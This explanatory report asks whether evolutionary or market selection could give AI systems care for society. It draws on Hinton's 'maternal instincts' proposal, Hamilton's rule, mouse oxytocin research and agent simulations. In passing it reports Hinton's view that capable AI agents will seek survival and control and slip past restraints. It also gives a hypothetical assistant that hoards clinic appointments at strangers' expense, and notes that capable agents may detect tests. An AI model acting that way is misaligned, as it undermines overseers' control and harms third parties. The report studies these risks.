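# Can selection produce AI systems that care about society, not only about their users?

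## The proposal and the terms it needs

Selection is the process in which variants that leave more copies become more common. In many animal species, it made the inclination to care for young common, because parents that fed and guarded their offspring left more descendants than parents that did not. Some researchers think that selection could produce care for people in artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a similar way. If caring systems leave more copies than uncaring ones, later systems will tend to care, even though no engineer wrote care into them.

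Interest in the idea comes mostly from a worry about control. People usually picture safe AI as machines that obey human orders, but it is hard to see why that arrangement would last once the machines are much more capable than people. A machine that wanted people to do well would not need to obey them to be safe. But an AI system devoted to its user could do a good deal of harm to everyone else, so selection would have to produce care for society as a whole.

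### Hinton's maternal instincts

The best-known call for caring AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the neural networks behind current AI. In August 2025 he told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that developers should build "maternal instincts" into their models. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported his reasoning. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, because both help with almost any task. He thinks trying to keep such agents submissive will fail because they will be clever enough to get around any restraints. So he looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and found only a baby controlling its mother.

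In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton used the baby and its mother only to illustrate how rare such control is, adding that evolution had to do a lot of work to bring it about. A year later, he was using the comparison as a design goal. Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, records him listing what evolution built into the mother: she cannot bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to the baby, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton thinks AI should likewise care more about people than about itself.

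In Zhao's interview, Hinton also answers the objection that a superintelligent system could rewrite its own code and delete its care for people. He said most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people would have the same reason to keep caring. This is a decent argument that care would last once it exists, but it doesn't explain how to create it. By the same reasoning, a system that cared about slightly the wrong thing would have just as good a reason to preserve that mistake.

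Hinton has kept repeating the proposal, with some changes of emphasis. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes his preference for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", on the grounds that you can fire an assistant but not your mother. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our* reports that he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far" at a Toronto conference in 2026. In September he said that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, rather than with human well-being (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He returned to the theme on 20 October at the Starmus festival in Tenerife (Magdaleno, 2026, *KI als Mutter*). He seems to have been less sure there that the care would last. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), relaying a report by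 the news agency EFE, says he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive the system's changes to its own code.

Not everyone at Ai4 liked the goal. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, quotes Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who heads the company World Labs, calling it "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, which most people would not associate with being a baby. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, preferred collaborative relationships between humans and AI.

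These disputes are about what to aim for, which is a separate question from how to get there. Hinton told the same audience that the technical route was not clear to him. When he does sketch one, engineers make the AI caring, and he cites evolution as a precedent. He told Zhao that people would build the AI mother as evolution built human mothers, and in Toronto he spoke of training AI to develop the instinct.

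This report examines a different claim, that selection could produce care without anyone specifying it. Someone who shares Hinton's goal might think selection a terrible way to reach it, and Li could reject the goal but still accept that selection will produce some sort of care. The animal precedent supports the selection claim up to a point, because a blind process did produce creatures that care, though mostly for their own young.

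### Growing a drive in order to study it

Two years before the Las Vegas talk, a research plan that falls between the two positions appeared on an online forum about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. The plan's premise is that nobody understands how a mother's care works well enough to program it. Evolution produced it by blind trial, so a blind search might produce it again, this time in an artificial network that researchers can pause, copy and take apart.

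The search would take place in a simulated world with many agents. At first, an agent earns reward for its own survival. Then a slower, weaker agent, the "baby", appears beside it, and the first agent's whole reward now depends on how long the baby stays alive. The baby gradually grows more capable, and in one variant it later has a baby of its own, and so on. The search could use evolution or gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to raise its score.

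If this process produces an agent that protects its baby in inventive ways, researchers would next test whether it still does so in very different surroundings, and look inside the network for the parts responsible. They would try to make the agent care for a different baby, and to find out when training produces an "off switch" like the one that leads some animals to abandon their young in hard times. The guess was that an agent with only one baby per lifetime would never acquire such a switch, because it would have no use for one. Researchers would wait until after these steps to rebuild the mechanism from scratch, without whatever else the search had added, and aim it at humans.

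Such a search should favor a general motive over a bundle of reflexes because the motive is simpler. A baby's troubles vary too much for a fixed list of procedures, and a clever parent that wants good things to happen to the baby will work out the procedures for itself. Good care may not look like care. For example, an agent that leaves its baby in an enclosure and walks off might be guarding the only entrance. Appearances can also mislead in the other direction, which is a reason not to train caring behavior directly, as some critics think would be simpler, because behavior that looks right to a trainer could have no caring motive behind it.

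The plan's proposer admitted that survival time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers want, and that a strong enough search will find ways to lengthen survival that no one would call care. Timing is also a problem, because very simple agents may be unable to care about anything, while agents capable enough to be worth studying may already be dangerous. And by writing "keep the baby alive" into the reward, the designer specifies the result of care and leaves only the motive to the search, so any care that emerges is not entirely unprompted.

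### The selection loop

Selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal copying. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a working example from the Kempner Institute at Harvard. Thousands of simple agents, each controlled by a small neural network, move about a grid looking for food and water. The agents learn nothing during their lives, but when one reproduces, its offspring inherit its network with random changes. Some changes make offspring better at gathering, and better gatherers reproduce more, so their traits become more common in the next generation. The process then repeats.

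A little arithmetic shows how strong the loop is. Let $p$ be the share of carers in a population, and let $w_c$ and $w_o$ be the average number of copies that a carer and a non-carer leave. These numbers are their fitness. The carers' share in the next round is

$$p' = \frac{p\,w_c}{p\,w_c + (1-p)\,w_o}$$

which means that the ratio of carers to non-carers changes by the factor $w_c/w_o$ every round. If carers start as one in a hundred and leave 10% more copies than the rest, they are a majority after 49 rounds. If caring costs them 10% of their copies, then after the same 49 rounds they are about one in 17,000.

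The formula has no term for the recipient of a caring act. Helping spreads if it raises the helper's copy count and declines if it lowers that count, however much good it does. Whether helping spreads therefore depends on what links it to copying. For animal parents the link is kinship, since the young carry copies of the parent's genes, and Hamilton's rule states when that link is strong enough. An AI system shares no genes with its users, so any link would have to come from somewhere else.

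Where selection for helping others comes from depends on who or what decides fitness. In the simplest case, a designer decides it by writing the score for an evolutionary algorithm. This is a program that varies a set of candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best and copies those with further changes. The designer can make the score reward helping others directly. This gives the designer a lot of control, but also full responsibility for how the score is defined, because the algorithm will keep anything that scores well.

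The Kempner Institute researchers didn't score their agents. Survival depended on how the agents fared in a simulated environment, a map of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares with 10,000 agents. Where food lay far from water, agents with good enough sensors evolved long journeys between the two, although no one had set this as a goal. The researchers also studied when agents evolved fighting, which is advantageous because the winner takes everything on a contested square. John reports that in small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished through early accidents, while large populations had time to recover. To evolve agents that care, a designer has to build a world where caring helps them survive, and then see which other behaviours also evolve.

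A market can also select AI systems, and this is the kind of selection that acts on the AI products people use. Companies release models, keep running the ones customers adopt, and build successors from them. Successive versions that share an inherited policy, such as the members of one model family, form a lineage. A lineage's fitness is roughly the number of copies in use plus the number of successors. This fitness results from many decisions about price, usefulness and how pleasant a model is to deal with, and no one specifies it explicitly. Developers deliberately change each version, so inheritance is looser than in a simulation, and the effects of selection are hard to separate from those of design.

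### Caring behaviour and a care drive

In all three settings, selection acts on what systems do, but Hinton wants them to have a particular motive for doing it. A care drive is a lasting internal motive to improve another's condition. Caring behaviour is any conduct that helps, whatever the reason, and an agent with no interest in others can have strong reasons to help them. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating in any single round, but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. When neither player knows which round is the last, a purely selfish player will often benefit from cooperating.

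One way to tell a care drive from helping for a payoff is to remove the payoff. A tester takes an agent whose help has always earned it something, stops its learning so that the test does not retrain it, and puts it in a situation where it can tell that helping earns nothing. An agent that helped for the payoff should then stop, while one with a care drive should keep helping, even if that leaves it somewhat worse off.

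An agent acting from blind habit would also carry on, so the test needs another step, in which the experimenter changes what the recipient needs. For example, an agent that used to bring food to a hungry baby now meets one that is well fed but in danger. If the agent is acting from habit, it will keep bringing food, whereas if it is motivated to improve the baby's condition, it should do something else. Failure at this step is harder to interpret, because the agent may have the motive but lack the ability. A duck, for instance, will face down a human to defend her ducklings and then lead them over a drain with gaps wide enough for them to fall through. Very capable agents may also guess that they are in a test, or expect their good reputation to benefit them later, in which case the experimenter has not removed the benefit of helping.

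The payoff in this test is different from the one that drives selection. A mother's care exists because it led to more descendants over many generations, but she may know nothing about that and want only for her child to be well. A drive can be real even if its history looks selfish. As long as helping brings a payoff, a calculating helper and a caring one may behave identically and leave equally many copies, in which case selection can't favor one over the other. Their behavior would differ once the payoff disappeared, for instance if AI systems no longer needed human approval to keep running, which is the situation Hinton is worried about.

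### Scope of care

The scope of care is the set of recipients whose welfare a system acts on. For an assistant with a care drive, this scope can range from one user to a whole society.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to get her an early appointment at a busy public clinic. The assistant could reserve twenty slots under slightly different details, let her choose one, and release the other nineteen the night before, too late for most other patients to use them. An assistant that cares only about its user would have no reason not to do this. One whose scope includes third parties would take into account that nineteen strangers would wait longer, and would book a single slot. An assistant with a still wider scope would consider what happens to the clinic when every patient has an assistant like it. All three might pass the payoff test with respect to the user, so evidence that an assistant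 has a care drive doesn't show that the drive extends beyond its user.

The maternal image leaves open whether an AI would care about society or only about its users, because a mother's care is for her own baby. Hinton appears to mean humanity when he says that "we" are the babies, but in Rogelberg's account of the same idea, the AI protects "human users". A presidential column of the Association for Psychological Science (APS) notes that teachers and therapists care for people who are not their children, but also that many kinds of care grow out of particular relationships. An AI with a drive to care for everyone would have to deal with people who want incompatible things. Hinton told Zhao that aligning AI with human values is like drawing a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles.

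At first glance, a market makes the narrow scope more likely. The woman who got her appointment may keep her subscription, but the nineteen strangers had no say in which assistant she used and probably never learned that she used one.

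## How natural selection built parental care

A newborn animal can do nothing to repay its mother, just as the patients who lost their slots could do nothing to reward or punish the assistant. The mother feeds it even though this often leaves her worse off. So helping can spread under selection even when the recipient gives nothing back, and biologists can explain well when this happens.

### Hamilton's rule

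At first sight, natural selection should not produce parental care. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) ask how selection can favor a gene that lowers the fitness of its own host. The question applies to mothers too because, as Gopnik (2023) points out in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, a mother loses the calories that go into her milk, which she could have used to stay alive and breed again.

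The biologist William Hamilton published an answer in 1964. An animal's relatives carry copies of many of its genes, so a gene for helping can lose copies through the helper and gain more of them through the relative who benefits. Hamilton's rule says that such a gene will become more common if

$$rb > c$$

The cost $c$ is how many fewer offspring the helper has over its lifetime because it helped. The benefit $b$ is how many more offspring the recipient has because of the help. The relatedness $r$ measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's version of the gene. In a species where each individual has two parents and there is no inbreeding, $r$ is 1/2 between a mother and her child and 1/8 between first cousins.

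Suppose a bird spends an extra week feeding a fledgling. As a result, she has 0.3 fewer future offspring on average, and the fledgling goes on to raise one more chick than it otherwise would have. If the fledgling is her own, $rb$ is 0.5, which is more than 0.3, so a gene for feeding it spreads. If it is her cousin, $rb$ is only 0.125, so the gene declines. The cousin would have to raise more than 2.4 extra chicks for the gene to spread. If the fledgling is unrelated, $r$ is zero and no benefit is large enough.

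Counting gene copies gives the same answer. If the mother has one copy of a rare gene for feeding, each of her offspring inherits it with probability 1/2, so forgoing 0.3 offspring loses 0.15 copies. The extra grandchick carries the gene with probability 1/4, a gain of 0.25 copies, while a cousin's extra chick would add only about 0.06, since it carries the gene with probability 1/16.

Relatedness, $r$, compares the recipient with a random member of the population because selection acts only on genetic differences. A gene for helping everyone equally would decline, because it would benefit animals with and without it to the same degree, while only those with it would bear the burden of helping. This answers the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn's objection that, since all members of a species share more than 99% of their genes, kin selection should lead everyone to help everyone.

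Biologists still argue about how much Hamilton's rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the most general form of the rule covers every case of natural selection, including cases where relatedness is zero or has nothing to do with family. In that form, $b$ and $c$ are statistical quantities calculated from the whole population. The rule can fail if $b$ and $c$ instead mean the difference that one act of helping makes, as most people would assume. According to *Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?*, whether it fails depends on how fitness responds to helping and on how the population is structured.

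Field data are also scarce. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found few tests of the rule in any species, although the birds they studied did survive less well if they helped at others' nests. These problems matter little for a mother and her young, because relatedness is high, she is rarely wrong about who her offspring are, and they often die without her.

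### The cues that trigger care

Although a mouse cannot calculate relatedness, her nest contains mostly her own pups, so if she picks up any pup that cries nearby, it will almost always be hers. Selection could therefore produce parental care through cues that usually come from a mother's own young, such as a cry, a smell or an infant's face, and through hormones that make a new mother respond to them. Where young animals mix more, mothers rely on more specific cues. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb soon after birth and then butts other lambs away.

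Mice readily care for pups that are not their own. *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice* reports that foster mothers took an average of 57 seconds to bring a set of scattered pups back to the nest and biological mothers took 67, a difference well within the noise. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* notes that recorded pup calls from a loudspeaker are enough to draw a mother towards the sound. Cuckoos exploit similar weaknesses in other birds.

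Pup retrieval is also the parental behavior whose mechanism researchers have measured best. A mouse pup outside the nest gives ultrasonic distress calls, which an experienced mother follows. Females that have never lived with pups mostly ignore the calls. *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition* (Marlin, Mitre and colleagues, 2015) tested whether oxytocin, a hormone important in birth and nursing, could make these females retrieve pups.

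Researchers took virgin females that did not retrieve pups, housed them with a mother and her litter, and injected some with oxytocin and others with saline. Within 12 hours, 20 of the 36 given oxytocin had retrieved a pup, compared with 6 of the 27 given saline. The saline group generally needed at least two days. In a third group, the researchers used light to switch on the animals' own oxytocin-producing neurons, and 5 of 7 retrieved. Living with a mother sped up retrieval but was not essential. Among virgins housed alone and tested with pups, oxytocin made no clear difference after two days, but after six days 9 of 19 had retrieved, compared with 2 of 16 given saline.

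Much of this effect seems to depend on hearing. When Marlin and colleagues temporarily silenced the left auditory cortex of experienced animals, retrieval fell from 97% to 49%. Silencing the right side had no significant effect, though they tried this in only five mice. After receiving oxytocin directly in the left auditory cortex, 12 of 16 virgins began retrieving within 12 hours, compared with 3 of 11 that received saline there. In recordings from individual neurons, pup calls set off strong, precisely timed firing in mothers and experienced virgins but not in naive ones, while plain tones had about the same effect in all three groups. Once the animals had learned to retrieve, drugs that blocked oxytocin receptors no longer made a significant difference, which suggests that the hormone is needed to start the behavior but not to maintain it. This result comes from only eight animals on one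 drug and three on another.

Mice can also learn maternal behavior by watching. In *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021) placed virgin mice behind a barrier while a mother retrieved her pups. When the barrier was clear, 12 of 19 virgins learned to retrieve pups, but only 2 of 18 did when it was opaque. Of ten virgins without oxytocin receptors, three learned behind the clear barrier. So even in mice, maternal behavior depends on experience as well as genes.

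Sharper hearing helps explain how a mouse notices a pup in trouble, but not why she wants to help it. *on oxytocin sensitive neurons in auditory cortex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly concludes that these neurons are not an important part of the explanation of human social instincts. A better place to look for the motive is the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell are necessary for the onset* (Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell, 2024) locates a step there that maternal care needs to get started. In their account, oxytocin changes pups from aversive to attractive for a female. Mouse mothers without these receptors abandon their first litters.

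Other animals come closer to passing the tests for a care drive described earlier. In *Social interdependencies*, van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026) argue that a parent that leaves its young in a nest to look for food needs a motive that persists when there is no cry to respond to, or it would not come back. They also cite experiments that varied how much help young marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, needed to get food. Adults kept sharing food when the young lacked the skill to get it out of a puzzle, but stopped sharing the same food when the young could easily reach it. An animal with a fixed habit of handing over food would have shared it in both cases.

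These animals are trying to reach the pup or stop the crying, not to spread their genes. The motive to care can operate even when it doesn't spread the parent's genes, most clearly in people, who adopt unrelated children and love them. In *Is Maternal Instinct Only for Moms?* (Gibbens, 2018), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy says that adoptive mothers go through hormonal changes similar to those in women who have given birth, and that both should count as biological mothers.

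### When mothers hold back

Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors a mother's care for her baby only up to a point, and the baby usually wants more. Real mothers therefore differ from Hinton's ideal mother, who puts her baby first.

Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, explained in 1974 why parents and offspring can disagree about parental care. Suppose another week of milk would raise a pup's chance of survival by 0.3 but wear the mother out so much that 0.4 fewer pups survive from her next litter. The mother is equally related to all her pups, so her genes do better if she stops. The pup is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling, so for its genes the loss of 0.4 siblings counts as 0.2. That is less than the 0.3 it gains, so its genes do better if the milk continues. Mother and pup can therefore be in conflict even when both correctly follow the same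 rule of weighing survival by relatedness. If the next litter has a different father, the siblings are only a quarter related, and the pup gains from nursing even longer.

Weaning tantrums are the visible result. Van Schaik and colleagues report that food sharing in marmosets declines because parents refuse to share, even though the young are still begging. A human parent who won't give in to a screaming toddler may be acting for the child's own good, but Trivers's argument is that some of the refusal benefits other children, including ones not yet born.

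In bad conditions, a mother may abandon her young. In a drought, the bird in the earlier example may lose her fledgling however well she feeds it. Suppose the extra feeding adds only 0.4 to the number of chicks the fledgling will later raise. Then $rb$ is 0.2, the cost is still 0.3, and selection favors a mother that abandons the fledgling and tries again next year. Hrdy has argued that abandonment and even infanticide are part of the evolved behavior of mothers, including human mothers, and tend to occur when food or help is short. She told Gibbens that giving birth does not automatically make a mother ready to nurture. The hormones of pregnancy prepare her to respond to her infant, and her attachment grows gradually as she responds.

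Marlin told Gibbens that some virgin female mice ate pups, and that oxytocin not only stopped them but led them to retrieve pups as mothers do. So the same brain can support either eating pups or caring for them, and its chemical state helps determine which the mouse does. The online research plan was meant to study this "off switch" in artificial agents. Animals evolved it because it let them save their effort for later young.

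### From offspring to strangers

People also help strangers, including ones they'll never meet again. In 2013, the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed that this altruism evolved from offspring care. On her account, the brain systems that make a mother rat fetch a pup also make a bystander jump into a river after a stranger's child. The response should be strongest when the victim resembles a helpless infant and needs immediate help that the observer knows how to give.

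Vickers, Seidler and colleagues, including Preston, tested the idea with charitable donations in *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* (2023). They wrote four versions of each of 12 causes, making the help either immediate or preparatory, and either heroic or nurturing. For a capsized boat, for example, the four were jumping in to save people, warming them up afterwards, making rescue harnesses, and buying blankets. Some causes helped babies and children, others adults. On each trial, participants earned a few tokens worth real money and chose how many to give away. Twenty-nine people did this in a brain scanner and another 117 at an ordinary computer.

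Participants gave 69.2% of their tokens to charities for the young and 56.4% to charities for adults. Immediate need raised donations slightly, by about half a percentage point for each step on a seven-point scale. The preference for the young grew with immediacy only when the help sounded nurturing. Participants whose donations followed this pattern most strongly had more activity in brain areas that prepare movement, even while they were only reading about the charity. Some of these areas had also been active when the same people imagined pulling an object towards themselves.

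The donations fit Preston's account, but people could prefer to help children for many other reasons. For example, a child has more years to lose, and most cultures teach that children come first. The brain result bears more directly on Preston's claim, because those other reasons wouldn't lead us to expect preparation for movement. But it is weaker evidence, since it rests on correlations across 29 people, and activity in these areas doesn't prove that anyone was preparing to rescue a baby.

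Better evidence comes from other species, where the chemistry of parental care is also involved in other relationships. Male prairie voles stay with one mate and help to raise the young, and Gopnik notes that oxytocin and a related hormone, vasopressin, underlie their attachment to both. Van Schaik and colleagues describe chimpanzees and other primates whose oxytocin rises when they groom a bonded partner, whether or not the two are related. They think evolution reused the mechanisms of parental care in stages, first for bonds between adult relatives, then for mates and friends, and then for relations within whole groups. The evidence is weaker for the later stages, and they judge it stronger for mates than for same-sex friends. Attachment to a friend is also very different from concern for strangers.

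*Prosociality in a despotic society* describes a rival account, the self-domestication hypothesis, in which selection acted against animals that were aggressive toward others. The survivors were more tolerant of company, and they became more willing to help as a by-product. On this view, people are kind to strangers because they became less inclined to attack them, and parental feeling need not have much to do with it. The two accounts could both be partly right, since an animal that attacks everyone who comes near has few chances to help. But they make different predictions. If Preston is right, infant-like cues should prompt helping even between adults. If helping came mainly from self-domestication, the least aggressive species should be the most helpful, regardless of how they care for their young.

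A third hypothesis is that care from helpers other than the mother played the main role. Hrdy and Burkart (2020) argue in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* that our ancestors could not have raised their slow-growing young without this help.

How to select for AI that cares about society depends on which of these explanations is closest to the truth. If general altruism grew out of narrow devotion, selecting for a strong attachment to one recipient might be a sensible first step. If it came from selection against aggression, a developer could get further by discarding every variant that harms anyone, and might never need to select for that attachment.

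### What carries over to AI

AI systems shaped by selection would probably rely on cues, as mice do. Selection would keep whatever responses happened to correlate with being copied. The systems might respond to a user's thanks or signs of distress without having any interest in being copied.

But because a user carries no copy of an assistant's policy, $r$ is zero, and under Hamilton's rule help can spread only if $c$ is negative, meaning that helping gains the assistant's lineage more copies than it loses. AI systems, however, can be closely related to each other. In the simulations that Taylor-Davies and colleagues ran, each new agent received its parent's network with small random changes, so their relatedness was close to 1, about twice that of a mother and her child. As long as several lineages compete, the kind of selection that produced maternal care would favor AI systems that look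 after their own copies, but it would not favor extending that care to humans.

AI systems also lack bodies. A mammal's hormones change at birth, just when a helpless infant that is almost certainly hers appears beside her. Touch then strengthens the bond, and van Schaik and colleagues think that grooming does something similar for adult primates. A chatbot has no such event to identify who deserves its care, and much of its information about a user's condition comes from what the user types. Developers could build a substitute signal, but they would have to choose it themselves, and it might not keep identifying the right people.

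The last difference is the length of human infancy. Gopnik reports that by the age of seven, chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat, while human children in foraging societies take at least fifteen years to become self-sufficient. Over that time, a parent's care can make an enormous difference to one child, so selection has a lot to act on. An assistant's user, by contrast, is usually a capable adult who may switch to a competitor next month. Gopnik also describes a parent's task as turning a creature that can't make its own decisions into one that can, so parents normally work towards the point where their care is no longer needed. Mammalian mothers evolved to raise young that grow up, but under Hinton's proposal people would remain the babies indefinitely, cared for by something that will always be more capable than they are.

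## Experiments that evolved helping in artificial agents

In a simulation, researchers can rerun evolution as often as they like under different conditions. For example, they could make infancy easier and see whether mothers still evolve to be devoted to their young, which nobody can do with real mammals. They can also check exactly what an evolved agent senses and does, which makes it easier to tell a care drive from behavior that merely helps.

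### Agents that feed their young

Taylor-Davies and colleagues built the closest artificial counterpart to a nursing mother. Their agents had no fitness score and no reward. The experiment started with 2,000 agents, each with a randomly weighted neural network, on a 100-by-100 grid, and the population was capped at 2,500. Plants sprouted on empty squares. Each agent started with 65 units of energy, lost 0.1 at every time step and another 1 whenever it acted, and died when it ran out. Eating a plant restored 20 units. An agent with at least 85 units could use 30 of them to produce an offspring, which appeared next to it with a slightly altered copy of its network.

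An agent could also feed another agent directly in front of it, giving it 20 units of its own energy. Feeding used two-thirds as much energy as producing a new offspring, and the feeder got nothing back. Each agent saw the 11-by-11 grid of squares around it, with markers showing which of its neighbors were infants and which were its own offspring. These markers let agents favor kin, but no rule encouraged them to.

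With relatedness close to 1, feeding should spread when the infant gains more from it than the parent loses. The researchers could not set the infant's gain directly, so they made infancy harder. Infants were agents younger than 100 time steps, which could not yet reproduce. In some simulations, infants got less energy from each plant than adults did. In others, they often failed when they tried to eat, or when they tried to move. At a setting of 0.5, for example, an infant got only 10 units of energy from a plant, or needed twice as many tries to eat it. Conditions for adults did not change, so a parent should have lost about as much as before by giving food away.

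To check that these handicaps mattered, the researchers first removed the feed action and measured infants' share of all deaths. The results were noisy, but infants generally died more often at the harsher settings. Then they restored the feed action and ran 20 simulations of 500,000 time steps at each setting. They estimated the benefit of feeding as the percentage by which fed infants outlived unfed ones. This probably overstates the benefit, because an infant that dies almost at once has had little chance to be fed and so usually counts as unfed. The error may be larger at harsh settings, where more infants die early.

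Measuring how selectively agents fed their own young took some care. Infants that can barely move stay close to their parents, so even an agent that fed whoever was in front of it would often feed its own offspring. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting a baseline:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{feedings of own offspring}}{\text{all feedings}} - \frac{\text{times facing own offspring}}{\text{times facing any agent}}$$

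If 60% of feedings go to the feeder's own offspring, but offspring make up 45% of the agents it faces, selectivity is only 0.15.

Agents fed each other more, and more selectively, in simulations where the estimated benefit was higher. But the benefit explained only about 25% of the variation in the amount of feeding and 12% of the variation in selectivity, with both on a logarithmic scale. Amount and selectivity were much more closely related to each other, with selectivity explaining 71% of the variation in amount overall and more than 80% within each type of handicap. The populations that fed most also aimed their food most narrowly at their own young. The care that evolved was therefore parental, with no sign of a growing concern for infants in general.

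Food can reach kin because parents recognize their young or because the young are nearby. To separate these explanations, Taylor-Davies and colleagues reran all the simulations twice, once with the offspring marker switched off and once with the marker on but each newborn placed on a random square. Both changes weakened the links between benefit and feeding, but random birthplaces weakened them much more. Without the marker, a parent that feeds the infant in front of it will still often feed its own. With random birthplaces, a parent can recognize its offspring but hardly ever meets them. A harsher infancy did not lead agents living among strangers' infants to feed them as readily as agents living near their own offspring did.

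The agents evolved helping behavior but not a care drive. They do well on the payoff test in one respect, since feeding never earned them anything. But they would fail the next step, in which the recipient's needs change. An agent could not tell a starving infant from a full one because it could not see an infant's energy level, and feeding was the only way it could help. Its network had no memory and did not change during its life. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest adding memory, so that parents could remember which infants are theirs and perhaps turn to caregiving later in life.

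Removing the fitness score does not guarantee that helping will evolve, either. John mentions no helping among the Kempner Institute's agents, whose worlds were much larger.

### Robots that share food

Taylor-Davies and colleagues could raise or lower the benefit of feeding only indirectly. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set the cost, benefit and relatedness directly. They simulated wheeled robots about two centimeters across, which foraged in groups of eight by pushing food items to the white wall of a small arena. Each robot inherited 33 genes, one for every connection in its neural network. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels. The third determined whether a robot that delivered an item kept a reward $c$ for itself or got nothing while the other seven robots split a reward $b$.

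The more reward a robot collected, the more likely it was to pass on its genes. The researchers set relatedness by filling the groups with different mixtures of clones. They combined five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots over 500 generations.

Sharing spread wherever $r$ was greater than $c/b$, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and almost disappeared wherever $r$ was lower. Where the two were equal, selection favored neither sharing nor keeping, so the average level of sharing stayed near its starting point of 50% while individual populations drifted far apart. The most relevant result for AI comes from unrelated robots at a ratio of 0.01. Almost none of them shared, even though the group gained a hundred times as much from a shared item as the robot that shared it lost. At the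 same ratio, nearly all robots with a relatedness of 0.25 or more shared.

The result is more convincing because the robots' genetics were complicated. Many mutations had large effects, and in one test 59% of mutations had a different effect depending on which version of another gene the robot carried. Biologists often advise caution about applying the rule under such conditions. The payoffs, however, were unusually simple. A shared item had the same value no matter how many other robots were sharing, while in nature the value of helping often depends on what others do.

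These robots helped more widely than the feeding agents did, since each shared item benefited the whole group. But a robot could not have singled out its own clones, because all the robots looked alike and none could remember past encounters. The researchers decided who was in each group, and sharing spread only when they filled it with relatives. Like the feeding agents, the robots evolved only behavior. They could not sense how much food the others had, and a single output determined whether they shared.

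Selection can even push helping between unrelated partners below the level that would occur by accident. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, 100 simulated robots without memory foraged in pairs for 500 generations. Helping, which here too was only behavior and not caring, became common when each robot's partner was its own clone. When partners were unrelated, all ten populations evolved into efficient foragers that rarely helped. To measure chance helping, the researchers made the partner invisible. The robots helped a visible partner less often than an invisible one, so they were actively avoiding partners they could see.

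### Evolving what an agent finds rewarding

The agents described so far could not learn, so selection had to act directly on their behavior. When agents learn during their lives, selection can instead act on what they find rewarding, and the agents learn how to get it. This is much closer to how a drive works in an animal.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, built such agents at the AI company DeepMind. Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions and learns by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. It also has a small reward network, which adds an internal reward to whatever the game pays. The total reward for agent $i$ is

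$$r_i = r_i^E + u_i(\mathbf{f}_i)$$

where $r_i^E$ is the reward from the game, $\mathbf{f}_i$ lists how much reward each player has received recently, and $u_i$ is the output of the reward network. If $u_i$ rises when other players do well, the agent learns as though their good fortune were partly its own. Selection acts on the weights of the reward network and so determines how much, and in what way, other players matter to the agent.

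The agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and clearing waste earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who strip the orchard quickly leave everyone with less later. Without reward networks, agents got almost no apples in Cleanup and only what they could grab quickly in Harvest.

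When Wang and colleagues gave each agent its own reward network, matched players at random and copied the agents that collected the most apples, scores did not improve in Cleanup and improved only moderately in Harvest. A reward network that makes its agent clean the water supply mostly benefits the other four players, whose networks are then copied more often, so the evolved networks tended to be selfish.

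Two changes to the setup produced cooperation. The first grouped recently cooperative players together, which worked very well as long as the agents also had reward networks. However, it requires a reliable measure of who cooperates, and agents outside a laboratory may not have one. The second gave all five players in a game the same reward network and copied that network according to the group's total score, while policy networks were still copied according to each player's own score. This worked about as well, even when players were grouped at random, and it performed as well as an aversion to inequality that other researchers had designed by hand.

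Of these experiments, this one comes closest to evolving a care drive. The agents acquired an internal reward that depended on how others were doing, and no one specified its form. In Cleanup, selection produced a simple version in which agents were rewarded when other players were. In Harvest, the network had two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues suggest may have been needed to guard against players taking too many apples. So selection fitted the motive to each game rather than producing general goodwill.

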